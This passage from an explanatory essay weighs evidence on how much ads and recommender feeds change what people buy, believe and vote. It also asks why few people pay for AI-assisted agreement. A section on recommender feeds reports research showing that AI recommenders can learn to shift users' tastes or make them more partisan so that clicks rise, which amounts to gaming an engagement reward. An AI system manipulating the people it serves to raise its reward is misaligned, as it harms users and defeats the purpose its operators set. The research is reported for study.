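but a resident acting alone has a reason to pay for it only if b > c.

If a good plan would be worth $25 to each of 2,000 residents and would cost $10,000 to find, finding it would leave the town $40,000 better off. Each resident could put in $5 and come out $20 ahead. But a resident who expects the others to pay does better by keeping her $5, since she can use the improved street either way. If enough people reason this way, the residents won't raise the $10,000. Economists use the term "public good" for something everyone can enjoy whether or not they paid for it.

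A shoe company can pay for advertising without anyone else's consent. If an extra sale costs it $10 in advertising and earns it $30 before that cost, it keeps $20. It will pay even when society gains nothing, because a customer taken from a rival is worth as much to it as one who is new to the market. Two rivals may therefore each have good reason to keep advertising even if their ads cancel out.

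Polis itself illustrates the problem. Its code is free, so a government that uses it gets the benefit without paying for the next version.

A council can avoid free riding by taxing everyone, as it does for roads. Governments are therefore the natural customers for consensus-building, and economics alone doesn't explain why they buy so little of it. The reasons may be partly political, since officials who pay for an open process lose some control over the result, and voters seldom reward anyone for preventing a conflict.

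Advertising has the further advantage of faster feedback. A platform can record a click within seconds and most purchases within days. The residents may need two years to find out whether the street plan works, and by then the council has changed and a new bypass has altered the traffic. Platforms also have far more cases to learn from. The Centre for Effective Dispute Resolution (CEDR), a British mediation body, estimated in 2023 that about 17,000 civil and commercial disputes a year went to mediation in England and Wales. The YouTube model described earlier trains on that many examples in six seconds.

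This explanation is weaker than it looks, because advertising also relies on a proxy, the click, in place of a sale that the ad caused. A mediation system could likewise learn from whether both sides accept a draft or sign an agreement. Like clicks, these signals would be imperfect, since people sometimes sign because they are tired and want to go home. Slow feedback would hold back a mediation company less if it had millions of cases and a paying customer.

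The mediator's task is also harder to define. An advertiser wants profitable sales, and a system can turn that into a single number. A mediator needs a plan that every party prefers to having no agreement:

value of the plan to party i > value of no agreement to party i, for every i.

Each added party makes this harder. If each has an independent 80% chance of accepting a given plan, two parties will both accept it 64% of the time, five will all accept it 33% of the time, and ten only 11%. Real parties' views are not independent, and a skilled mediator revises the plan until more of them can accept it. Ad platforms also have several parties to satisfy, because an ad that pleases the advertiser may drive users away. They assign a monetary value to annoyance and subtract it from the ad's score, but shopkeepers and cyclists have no agreed rate for trading parking spaces against safety.

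### Where people do pay for agreement

If the public-good explanation is right, people should pay for agreement wherever few parties are involved and one of them can keep much of the gain. The economist Mancur Olson argued more generally in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups can often provide themselves with shared benefits that large groups fail to provide. Several markets fit the prediction.

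Commercial mediation is the oldest of them. Two companies in a contract dispute each expect a trial to be expensive, so they hire a mediator and usually split the fee. In CEDR's survey, mediators reported that about nine in ten cases settled on the day or soon afterwards. At an assumed fee of £5,000 a case, 17,000 cases a year would bring mediators £85 million, many times the known budgets for agreement software. Companies pay even though sparse feedback makes learning slow and every case has at least two sides to satisfy. These difficulties therefore can't explain why a dispute has no sponsor, though they may explain why people rather than machines have done most of the mediating.

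Online marketplaces had a reason to automate dispute resolution because they had so many disputes. Colin Rule, who ran dispute resolution for eBay and its payment service PayPal, has said that the system handled about 60 million disputes a year and that software settled around 90% of them without staff. Most were about goods that had not arrived or did not match their description, or buyers who had not paid. The buyer and seller each entered their account of what had happened, and the software offered the usual remedies and passed the case to a person if they still disagreed.

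The companies paid because they kept the benefit. In *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress* (2012), Rule compared buyers' activity before and after their first dispute and found that it generally rose, even among those who lost. It fell among buyers whose cases took more than about six weeks. People who file disputes may have been becoming more active anyway, so the comparison does not prove that the process caused the increase. The findings still gave eBay a commercial reason to settle disputes quickly.

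The European Union tried something similar as a public service. From 2016 its website let shoppers propose an independent dispute-resolution body to any online trader in the bloc. The EU closed the site in July 2025, after finding that only about 200 cases a year reached such a body through it. Traders could ignore the request, which was harder for sellers on eBay because the company controlled their accounts and often the payment.

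In this comparison, automated supplier negotiation comes closest to the AI systems. Walmart has thousands of small suppliers, and its buyers never had time to negotiate each contract. It hired Pactum, a company whose chatbot proposes trades, such as a discount in return for faster payment or a longer contract. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues described the first trial, which involved 89 suppliers, in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022). The chatbot reached deals with 64% of the suppliers, against a target of 20%, and took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and got more time to pay.

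Each of those suppliers accepted its deal, so the chatbot found terms that both sides could endorse. But it worked for Walmart, which set its goals and limits. A neutral mediator might have found deals that suited the suppliers better, and nobody in this market was paying for one.

These businesses show that when two identifiable parties have a dispute about money, people will pay for agreement and software can supply some of it. They mostly don't handle disputes over streets, school boundaries or immigration, where thousands of people have a stake and no company can bill them for the benefit.

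### Is advertising itself a way to coordinate?

Eric Seufert, an analyst of the digital ad business, rejects the division this comparison has drawn so far between advertising and coordination. In Mobile Dev Memo's *The Prosperous Society*, a podcast series he released in full in July 2026, he calls personalized advertising "coordination infrastructure" for the economy.

Seufert is arguing against the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who held in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that producers use advertising to create the wants their products satisfy. Seufert thinks this was a reasonable account of a time when national television showed everyone the same detergent. Online shops now list hundreds of millions of products, many of which suit only a few people. No one could browse them all, and the maker of a niche product can't afford to advertise it to everybody. An ad system finds the people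 already inclined to want the product, so in Seufert's terms the system mostly routes existing demand.

Seufert supports this with the economics of mobile apps, where a few heavy spenders can determine whether a campaign makes money, so the advertiser's main problem is finding them. He also cites Apple's 2021 privacy change, which let iPhone users refuse tracking across apps. He had argued that the change would make advertising less efficient without eliminating demand.

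Seufert's account fits what is known about the systems, which learn to predict who will respond. If he is right, the size of the industry is poor evidence that it has built a superhuman persuader, because advertisers are mainly paying to be matched with customers. He accepts that persuasion plays some part and that an ad's wording and branding can matter. Experiments are needed to measure how large that part is. The survival of demand after Apple's change does not settle it, because demand would also have survived if ads had created a modest share of it.

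The matching is also imperfect, because the auction weighs bids alongside predicted interest. A runner may see the ad for shoes she is half as likely to buy, even if a competing ad is equally good, because their maker earns more per pair and bids more than twice as much.

Better matching would not settle the dispute over the street. Markets accommodate different tastes by giving people different things, and personalization takes this further, so that the trail runner and the marathon runner each see shoes that suit them. But on a given afternoon, the street is either open or closed to cars for both the shopkeeper and the cyclist. One of them has to live with an outcome they didn't choose, unless somebody finds a plan both can accept, such as closing the street only at weekends.

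Friedrich Hayek and others in the liberal tradition that Seufert draws on argued that markets let people cooperate without sharing the same aims, so a society that leaves more to markets has fewer questions to settle jointly. Instead of arguing about cars, a town could sell the street to a company and let it charge drivers, but the residents would still have to decide together whether to sell, at what price and on what terms.

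## How much do ads change what people buy and how they vote?

Facebook lets advertisers measure an ad's incremental effect with a lift test, as Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) explain in *Close Enough?*. Before the campaign starts, Facebook randomly splits the target audience into a test group and a control group. The ad competes in the auction for people in both groups, but when it wins the auction for someone in the control group, Facebook shows the second-place ad instead. The control group therefore sees what it would have seen if the campaign had never run.

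### Extra customers per $1,000

Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, ran tests of this kind on tens of thousands of live campaigns during one week in the autumn of 2021. Two of the four researchers worked at Meta at the time. For 5% of each campaign's audience and budget, Meta delivered the ads as usual, to people its model expected to buy, based on purchase data from tracking pixels. For another 5%, Meta delivered the ads to people a model expected to click, since it can observe clicks without outside data. The researchers withheld the ads from a tenth of the people in each group.

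Most of these experiments were too small to show whether a single campaign worked. In the median campaign, about 6,900 people in the first slice could see the ad, and seven bought something. Wernerfelt and colleagues therefore pooled 70,909 campaigns to estimate how much the true effects varied after accounting for random noise.

The median campaign paid $38.16 for each customer it would not otherwise have had. Optimizing for clicks instead lost the median campaign 6.2 extra customers per $1,000, which raises the cost of each one by 31%, to $49.93:

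purchase data: $1,000 ÷ $38.16 = 26.2 extra customers

clicks only: $1,000 ÷ $49.93 = 20.0 extra customers.

The six additional customers reflect only the gain from giving the model a better target. This comparison doesn't measure the full value of optimization, because the click version also used a model, with some tracking data, to choose who saw the ads instead of showing them at random.

About 10% of campaigns would have gained more extra customers by optimizing for clicks than for purchases. Wernerfelt and colleagues think this is because optimizing for purchases sent some ads to people who would have bought anyway. Optimizing for purchases worked better for the other 90%. The experiment did not include uplift modelling, which might work better than either.

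The cost per extra customer ranged from $5.86 at the 10th percentile to $241.95 at the 90th. Advertisers that had recently spent less than the median on Meta paid $12.37, while those that had spent more paid $74.06, possibly because the first dollars reach the most receptive people and later dollars reach less receptive people. Without purchase data, small advertisers would also lose more customers than large ones, 17.6 per $1,000 spent compared with 3.8.

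Whether $38.16 per extra customer is a good price depends on the advertiser's margin. A shoe company that earns $30 on a pair before advertising costs would lose about $8 on each extra customer, unless that customer bought again. Some customers do return. In a single week six months later, Wernerfelt and colleagues found 8.9 extra buyers per $1,000 of purchase-optimized ads, compared with about 6.5 for click-optimized ads.

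Repeat purchases could mean that tracking data help people find products they like. But follow-up ads, habit or addiction could also explain them, so the experiment doesn't show that the customers were better off. It also didn't put a value on their privacy. Some of the extra customers may have come from rivals, so the gains don't necessarily mean that total spending rose.

The main sample also left out the 63% of campaigns that had too few purchases for Meta's model to work properly, and including them raises the estimated cost per customer. But the experiment missed purchases in physical shops and purchases by people who had refused tracking, so it understated the ads' effect.

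### Two extra buyers in 10,000

An ad can have a low cost per customer even if its effect on each person is weak, because showing an ad costs so little. Gordon and colleagues measured the effect per person in 663 large experiments that advertisers ran on Facebook in the United States, starting between November 2019 and March 2020. The median experiment lasted 30 days and covered about 7.4 million people. Lift here means the extra actions an ad caused, as a percentage of the actions that the people who saw it would have taken without it.

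| Outcome | Median lift in experiments | Extra actions per 10,000 people who saw the ad (median) | Median lift by double machine learning | Median lift by matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page views and other early steps | 29% | 30 | 83% | 173% |
| Adding to a cart and other middle steps | 18% | 10 | 58% | 176% |
| Purchases, sign-ups and app launches | 5% | 2 | 24% | 64% |

Ads are much better at getting people to look at a product than at getting them to buy it. A gain in clicks, such as AdLlama's, may therefore lead to a considerably smaller gain in purchases.

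The medians for purchases imply that about 40 people in 10,000 would have bought without the campaign and 42 bought with it. These figures are rough because the two medians may come from different campaigns. The advertisers may also be atypical, because they chose to run experiments.

The last two columns show estimates made without a control group. Many advertisers run a campaign and compare people who saw the ad with people who did not. Gordon and colleagues imitated them by setting aside their own control groups and using as a comparison the people in the test group whom the ad never reached, 23% of the group in the median experiment. Matching compares people who saw the ad with people who did not but had a similar predicted chance of seeing it. Double machine learning also predicts who is likely to buy, and uses both predictions to correct for differences between the groups. Both methods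 used more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, more than an advertiser could normally get.

They still overstated the effect on purchases about fivefold and thirteenfold. People who saw the ads spent more time online, which gave them more chances both to see an ad and to buy something. The delivery system had also favoured people it predicted would buy. In the example above, 42 people out of 10,000 bought, and 40 of them would have bought anyway. An analyst who put that second number at 34 would calculate a lift of 24% instead of 5%, so an error of six people in 10,000 would make the ad look about five times as effective as it is.

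Gordon and colleagues mainly blame missing data, because platforms don't usually store everything the auction used to choose who saw an ad. In later work, they trained a model on 2,226 Meta experiments to predict the effects of other campaigns. Konitzer (2026) reports in *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* that the model explained 88% of the variation in those effects, whereas counting purchases within seven days of a click explained 19%. Companies may therefore need fewer experiments, but they still need some to train the model.

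Konitzer, who works for a company that sells ad measurement, argues that counting clicks can also make ads look too weak. If a woman sees shoes on a video app and buys them from a marketplace she trusts more, a click count doesn't credit the app. A randomized test that counted purchases everywhere would include that sale. His argument rests on a theoretical model, not on sales data.

### Ads matched to personality

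A particular technique could be more effective than these averages suggest. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* recounts how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy involved in Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, claimed to have changed people's votes by exploiting psychological weaknesses that it inferred from their online behaviour.

The best-known field evidence for psychological targeting comes from commercial ads. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) used Facebook likes to identify people who were probably extraverted or introverted, or more or less open to new experiences, and showed them ads written for one type or the other. In three campaigns that reached about 3.5 million people, matched ads got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalized ones.

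The 50% figure came from a beauty retailer's campaign that reached 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases. If the matched and mismatched groups were the same size, about 15 in every 100,000 women bought something after seeing a matched ad, compared with about 10 after a mismatched one. Even if personality matching caused the whole difference, it changed the behaviour of very few people.

The wording may not have caused the whole difference. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected that Facebook had not randomly assigned people to ads, because its delivery system looks for the best audience for each ad separately. Suppose an ad about parties and an ad about quiet confidence both target extraverted women. If students who buy a lot of make-up click on the first ad, the system will show it to more students like them, while the second ad will go increasingly to women who seldom buy make-up.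 The party ad would then sell more even if the wording made no difference to any individual. Matz and her co-authors replied that this was highly unlikely to explain their results. Outsiders could do little to check, because Facebook told advertisers only the age and gender of the people who saw each ad.

*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) uses Meta's internal data to measure how often different versions of an ad reach different kinds of people. Four of the five researchers work for Meta, one of them part-time. They compared the audiences for different versions of an ad in 181,890 A/B tests on 86 characteristics. In 22% of the comparisons, the averages differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. In 3,204 lift tests, only 0.16% of the differences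 between test and control groups were that large.

Meta designs its A/B tests to measure how each ad does with the audience the system finds for it, which is what an advertiser choosing between two ads wants to know. But a researcher testing whether the wording persuades people has to keep the audience the same, which is difficult. Even when both versions had the same goal, target audience, budget and bidding rules, 14.4% of the audience differences exceeded the threshold in tests optimized for conversions, and 5.1% did in tests optimized only for product awareness. Burtch and colleagues found three tests that met their strictest conditions, and 17 more when they searched two years of older data. The audiences in those 20 tests were well balanced.

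This makes a 50% advantage in a test of that design weak evidence of psychological influence. It does not prove the 2017 result wrong, because the delivery system has changed a great deal since then.

Later experiments avoided the problem by controlling who read which message. In studies with 1,788 participants, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles were more influential than untailored ones. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* found that political messages matched to personality kept their advantage even when a pop-up warned readers about the targeting. Participants in such studies read the messages because researchers ask them to, while people on Facebook can scroll past. *Testing theories of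 political persuasion using AI* describes the research on political microtargeting as "more muted and conditional", although campaign staff clearly believe in targeting.

### Political ads

Most tests of political advertising vary one campaign's ads, but *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) tested the removal of all political ads. During the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta replaced all political ads in the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers with other ads. The experiment covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, including the control groups. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political ads a week. The academic researchers worked with Meta but had the final say over the analysis.

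Removing the ads had no detectable effect on what people knew about politics, how polarized they were, whether they thought the election was legitimate, what they thought of Trump, or whether they voted. For knowledge and polarization, the experiment was precise enough to rule out effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations. The gap in political knowledge between people with and without a college degree was about 15 times that limit.

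The result for votes is less clear-cut. The Facebook ads gained a person's own party an estimated two net votes per hundred people, counting a switch from one candidate to the other as two votes, with an uncertainty range from just below zero to 4.2. Effects of that size could decide a close state, so the experiment doesn't show that political ads are harmless or useless. However, both parties advertised mainly to their own supporters, so their gains would largely have cancelled out. Nearly half of the presidential ads were fundraising appeals, and only about a quarter were meant to persuade.

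Such ads can still be worth buying. They cost about $25 per thousand showings, so the central estimate implies roughly $71 per net vote, or about 14 net votes per $1,000. The range includes both zero and 30 net votes per $1,000, while earlier research found about six for television ads. The experiment also could not rule out that $1,000 of ads brought in $2,208 in donations.

Allcott and colleagues converted the results of earlier field experiments to the same scale:

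| Election | Net votes per 1,000 ad showings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| US president, 2020 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| US state legislature, 2012 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Texas Republican primary, 2014 | 0.70 | 1.28 |
| Berlin state, 2016 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Florida, US House, 2018 | −0.38 | 7.96 |
| Mexican municipalities, 2018 | 23.1 | 14.2 |

None of these estimates is two standard errors from zero, and some of the experiments could have missed a substantial effect. *Does digital advertising affect vote choice?* (Coppock, Green and Porter, 2022) reports an experiment in Florida that randomized Democratic-leaning ads by ZIP code. People saw the ads 1.1 million times, and the estimated effect on vote share was very small, but the standard error is large enough that the ads could have gained 15 votes per thousand showings. The Mexican ads told voters how their local incumbents had performed. If their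 larger effect is real, ads may matter more when voters have heard little else about the candidates, unlike in the 2020 presidential race.

A 2020 experiment tested sustained anti-Trump advertising with 2 million voters in five battleground states. The programme spent $8.9 million over eight months, and people in the treatment group saw an average of 754 ads. Overall turnout did not measurably change. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points (standard error 0.2) among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points (standard error 0.3) among those who leaned towards Trump. The ads may therefore have moved turnout slightly in opposite directions in the two groups.

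Ads that get attention don't necessarily affect voting either. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reports three randomized trials of ads that encouraged people from under-registered groups to register to vote. The ads reached many people and got relatively high engagement, but had no detectable effect on registrations.

Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, report larger effects for ads that discouraged people from voting in 2016. Some of the ads came from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian disinformation operation, and one urged Black voters to boycott the election. Thousands of volunteers installed software that recorded the ads they saw, and the researchers matched the volunteers to official voting records. Turnout was 1.86 percentage points lower among people who had seen such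 ads than among those who had not, after the researchers balanced the two groups on 35 characteristics. The gap was about 17 points among non-White voters in battleground counties where minorities were the majority, though that estimate is imprecise.

Advertisers and delivery systems, not chance, determined who saw these ads. In Gordon and colleagues' experiments, adjusting for 5,000 characteristics was not enough to correct for that kind of selection. Kim and colleagues argue that self-selection can't explain the gap, because people don't choose which ads they see, and their result held in several checks, including one using turnout in 2012. Yet people who saw the suppression ads did not vote significantly less than people who saw no political ads. Kim and colleagues' figure of 4.7 million lost votes would also require about 250 million people to have seen the ads, roughly every adult in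 the country.

They have a good point, though, that an ad aimed at a small group could do real harm to that group and barely change the average in a national sample. A randomized test would be hard to justify, because researchers would have to knowingly show voters messages meant to keep them from voting.

### Reach, prediction and force

Advertising clearly reaches people on a large scale. The 663 Facebook experiments alone showed ads 38 billion times. Advertising also wins customers cheaply. The median campaign in Wernerfelt and colleagues' sample spent about $40 for each new customer, so a salesperson paid $20 an hour would have to win one every two hours to match it.

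The evidence on how well the models predict is good but incomplete. In experiments, models with better purchase data brought advertisers more customers they would not otherwise have had, so their predictions have commercial value. It is very likely that no human could pick audiences as well across thousands of campaigns at once, but the experiments compared models only with each other, not with a skilled human media buyer given the same budget.

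The measured effects of ads give no evidence of superhuman persuasive power. The typical Facebook campaign showed its ad about four times to each person it reached and gained two extra buyers for every 10,000 people reached. In a single conversation, a chatbot openly trying to persuade people has shifted their opinions far more than any of the political ads studied shifted votes, although opinions are easier to shift than votes.

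*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, phone calls, mail and ads in the United States. Its best estimate of the effect of these methods on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero.

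## Do recommender feeds change people or only predict them?

A typical Facebook campaign shows a person its ad about four times. The feed around the ad can show the same person hundreds of posts a day for years, so it has far more opportunity to change what people want and believe.

*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a US Senate subcommittee, gives the best-known version of this worry. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued that recommenders trained to maximize clicks learn to change users' behaviour gradually until their choices are easier to predict, rather than learning to find content that suits them. He thought that people with extreme tastes are probably more predictable, so an algorithm could polarize its users even if it wasn't designed for a political purpose. His evidence came from theory and simulations, and he said the companies were too secretive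 for anyone to test the idea in large experiments.

### Why changing a user can pay

Suppose a feed shows a man one post today and one tomorrow. He has a 30% chance of clicking on a post about gardening and a 20% chance of clicking on one about crime. The gardening post doesn't change his tastes. The crime post unsettles him and raises his chance of clicking on another crime post tomorrow to 50%.

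| Posts shown | Clicks expected today | Clicks expected tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening, then gardening | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Crime, then crime | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

A short-sighted system, which maximizes the next click, shows him gardening on both days. A long-sighted system, which maximizes the total, shows him crime. It gives up a tenth of a click today to gain two tenths tomorrow. If the system counts each of tomorrow's clicks as a fraction d of one of today's, crime wins when

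0.2 + 0.5d > 0.3 + 0.3d,

which is true whenever d is above one half. Both systems can have the same perfectly accurate predictions, and they differ only in how far ahead they count.

The numbers in this sum could be the same if the second kind of post were about jazz instead of crime, and he slowly came to love jazz, because a reward based on clicks doesn't measure whether he has acquired a taste or a new anxiety.

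Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated a larger version of this problem in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Users with some tastes chose less randomly than users with others, and users' tastes drifted towards what they expected the feed to offer. A long-sighted recommender moved users towards a single region of taste and earned an engagement score of 7.49, compared with 5.71 for a short-sighted one. Judged by users' original tastes, its recommendations were worth almost nothing (−0.08, against 1.99 for the short-sighted system). The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. When the researchers penalized the long-sighted system for moving users away from their original tastes, or from the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations, its engagement score fell to 5.28 and its value by the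 original tastes rose to 6.21.

In a simpler simulation, a recommender learned to get more clicks by making users more partisan. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulated a recommender that chose 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The simulation assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes people more partisan, which some studies of social media support. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. The recommender used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed her right-wing articles, which she seldom clicked but which made her more strongly left-wing. She was then more likely to click on left-wing articles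 for the rest of the session. The recommender learned to treat every user this way except the centrist.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering and give a test for it. A recommender exploits tampering if it ever makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences. The test does not depend on the system's intent. It works only with simulated users, because nobody can train a real platform's recommender on people whose preferences are unaffected by what it shows them.

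The simulations show that a recommender can learn this strategy, but each team designed its simulated users so that changing them would increase the system's reward. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a system that plans ahead would act on its incentive to change users. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of this kind happens in practice.

### How far ahead do platforms look?

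Carroll and colleagues say platforms have traditionally used short-sighted recommenders, though YouTube, Meta and others have published work on long-sighted ones. X's published formula is short-sighted because it adds up the predicted responses to each post and has no term for what the user will want later. Kuaishou's reinforcement learning bases its reward on a whole list of ads, which covers a longer period than one click but far less than a year.

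Making a recommender short-sighted protects users less than it seems to. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out that a recommender judged on accuracy can improve by predicting its users better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict, whether by changing their interests or driving the others away. A short-sighted learner normally can't discover the second way, because the benefit arrives too late to affect its training. Krueger and colleagues describe the incentive in this case as present but hidden.

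They tested whether it stays hidden by having a program play a game against its own past self. In each round, defecting scored half a point more than cooperating but lowered the program's score in the next round by a full point. Programs trained only on the current round's reward nearly always defected, as they should. The researchers then added a second process, which trained many programs side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the programs now learned to cooperate, although each one still trained on immediate reward alone. In a simulated news feed, the same process made predictions accurate sooner and changed users' interests more. As a remedy, the researchers kept moving each program to a different copy of the environment so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the game but not in the news feed.

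A/B testing is a selection process of this kind, so a test that runs for months could favour a version that changes people's tastes, even if its model predicts only the next click. A seven-day test like Douyin's leaves little time for tastes to change, so it would mostly favour better prediction.

### Chips and salad

A feed can also serve people badly without changing them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why engagement is a poor guide to what people want, using the example of a party guest who eats a whole bowl of crisps. The host concludes that she loves them and refills the bowl, while she is hoping that somebody will take it away. If she had finished a bowl of salad, refilling it would have been right.

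Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a considered side. After each item in the feed, there is a probability q that the considered side still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item is tempting enough for the impulsive side to carry on regardless. While her considered interest lasts, an item is worth v on average, and each item takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. Kleinberg and colleagues derive

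expected items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each line covers the part of the session she wants, and the second covers the part in which she can't stop. If the net benefit would be negative, her considered side keeps her off the platform. With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, making the feed more tempting has these effects:

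| Chance that an item tempts her to continue (p) | Items per session | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Engineers who watched only the second column would see steady progress until she deleted the app. They also couldn't tell a tempting feed from a good one. If better videos held her considered interest for 14 items instead of 10, the session would be as long as in the third row, but she would gain 7 instead of 1.

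Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to make its users happy, so all the harm in their model comes from misreading users' behaviour. Tempting content can still be good for users. A funny video may appeal to both a person's impulses and their considered preferences, in which case engagement and benefit rise together up to a point. The model also assumes that people judge correctly whether a visit will be worth it, which is optimistic for most people.

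There is field evidence that feeds mispredict what people want in this way, at least about politics. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, then asked about all of them in random order. People wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the latest ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed.

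Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a similar result for 715 X users who filled in a questionnaire about their values. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. People may claim in surveys to want worthier posts than they do, but that bias seems unlikely to explain why they rejected the algorithm's political tweets and accepted the rest.

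### Time

Ranking clearly affects how much time people spend on a platform. In autumn 2020, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. Facebook users with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time there than those who kept the algorithmic feed.

The order of posts in a feed can change which ones people choose without changing what they think of them. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular feed with the same ten posts in different orders. Moving a post from the top to sixth place or lower cut the odds that someone would choose it by about 40%, although participants rarely mentioned position as a reason. The move did not change their ratings of the post's relevance, trustworthiness or quality.

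People may spend more time on a feed because it is a better product. The best evidence that some of this time is unwanted comes from *Digital Addiction*, a 2022 paper by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song. In an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, they paid some participants to cut back on social media for three weeks. These participants still used it less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Others could set their own daily limits, without payment, and their use fell by about 16%. People who were already spending as long as they wanted would have had no reason to set a limit that affected them. Using a model fitted to these results, the economists estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

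Feeds do change people in this respect, because using them today makes people more likely to use them tomorrow. But the experiment measured how habit-forming whole apps are, including messages from friends, so we can't tell from it how much of the habit comes from ranking.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and both companies said they would appeal. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Her lawyers focused on design features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, because American law shields platforms from most claims about what their users post. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, mainly for misleading the public about how safe its apps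 were for children.

The Los Angeles verdict showed that a jury can hold a company liable for the way it designs its apps, but it is weak evidence about users in general. The jurors had to decide whether design was a substantial cause of one woman's injuries, not how much it harms the average teenager. The settlements are even weaker evidence, since companies also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

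### Mood

The Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' study also reported how each tweet made them feel. The algorithm's tweets left them angrier than the chronological ones by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. They also felt somewhat more anxious and sad, but happier by 0.12 standard deviations. The researchers had expected less anger and more happiness because they thought people would return to a platform that cheered them up. The gap in anger was larger for political tweets, whose authors seemed 0.75 standard deviations angrier in the algorithm's selection than in the chronological one.

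These are reactions to single tweets, reported moments after reading them. Longer experiments have mostly tested leaving a platform. When researchers paid people to deactivate Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 election, a combined measure of happiness, anxiety and depression improved by about 0.06 standard deviations, compared with about 0.04 for Instagram. If quitting a platform improves the average user's mood so little, ranking alone probably has only a small lasting effect on average mood, though some people may suffer much more.

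### Opinions

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment with 23,377 American users. For three months around the 2020 election, Facebook showed some of them fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such posts made up 36% of what they saw, compared with 54% in the control group. The change had no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes, including how extreme people's views were and whether they believed false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

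Part of the explanation may be that political posts made up only 6.9% of the median user's Facebook feed. The posts that replaced the like-minded ones also came mostly from neutral sources, so few people saw many arguments from the other side.

The Meta experiments were also limited because they altered a feed people had already used for years. If the algorithm had changed their opinions in 2014, changing the feed in 2020 might not change them back. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could examine this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* because X lets users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In 2023 they randomly assigned active American users to one or the other for seven weeks. The experiment had 4,965 participants, according to Nature Asia, and the assignment turned the algorithm on for some and off for others.

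Switching on the algorithm moved people's opinions to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had little effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that it promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news outlets. It also led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was off, so the activists' posts still appeared in their chronological feeds.

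That explanation for the asymmetry is convincing, but there may be another. The people who switched the algorithm on had been using the chronological feed, and they may have been easier to influence than those who were used to the algorithm, for reasons unrelated to whom they followed.

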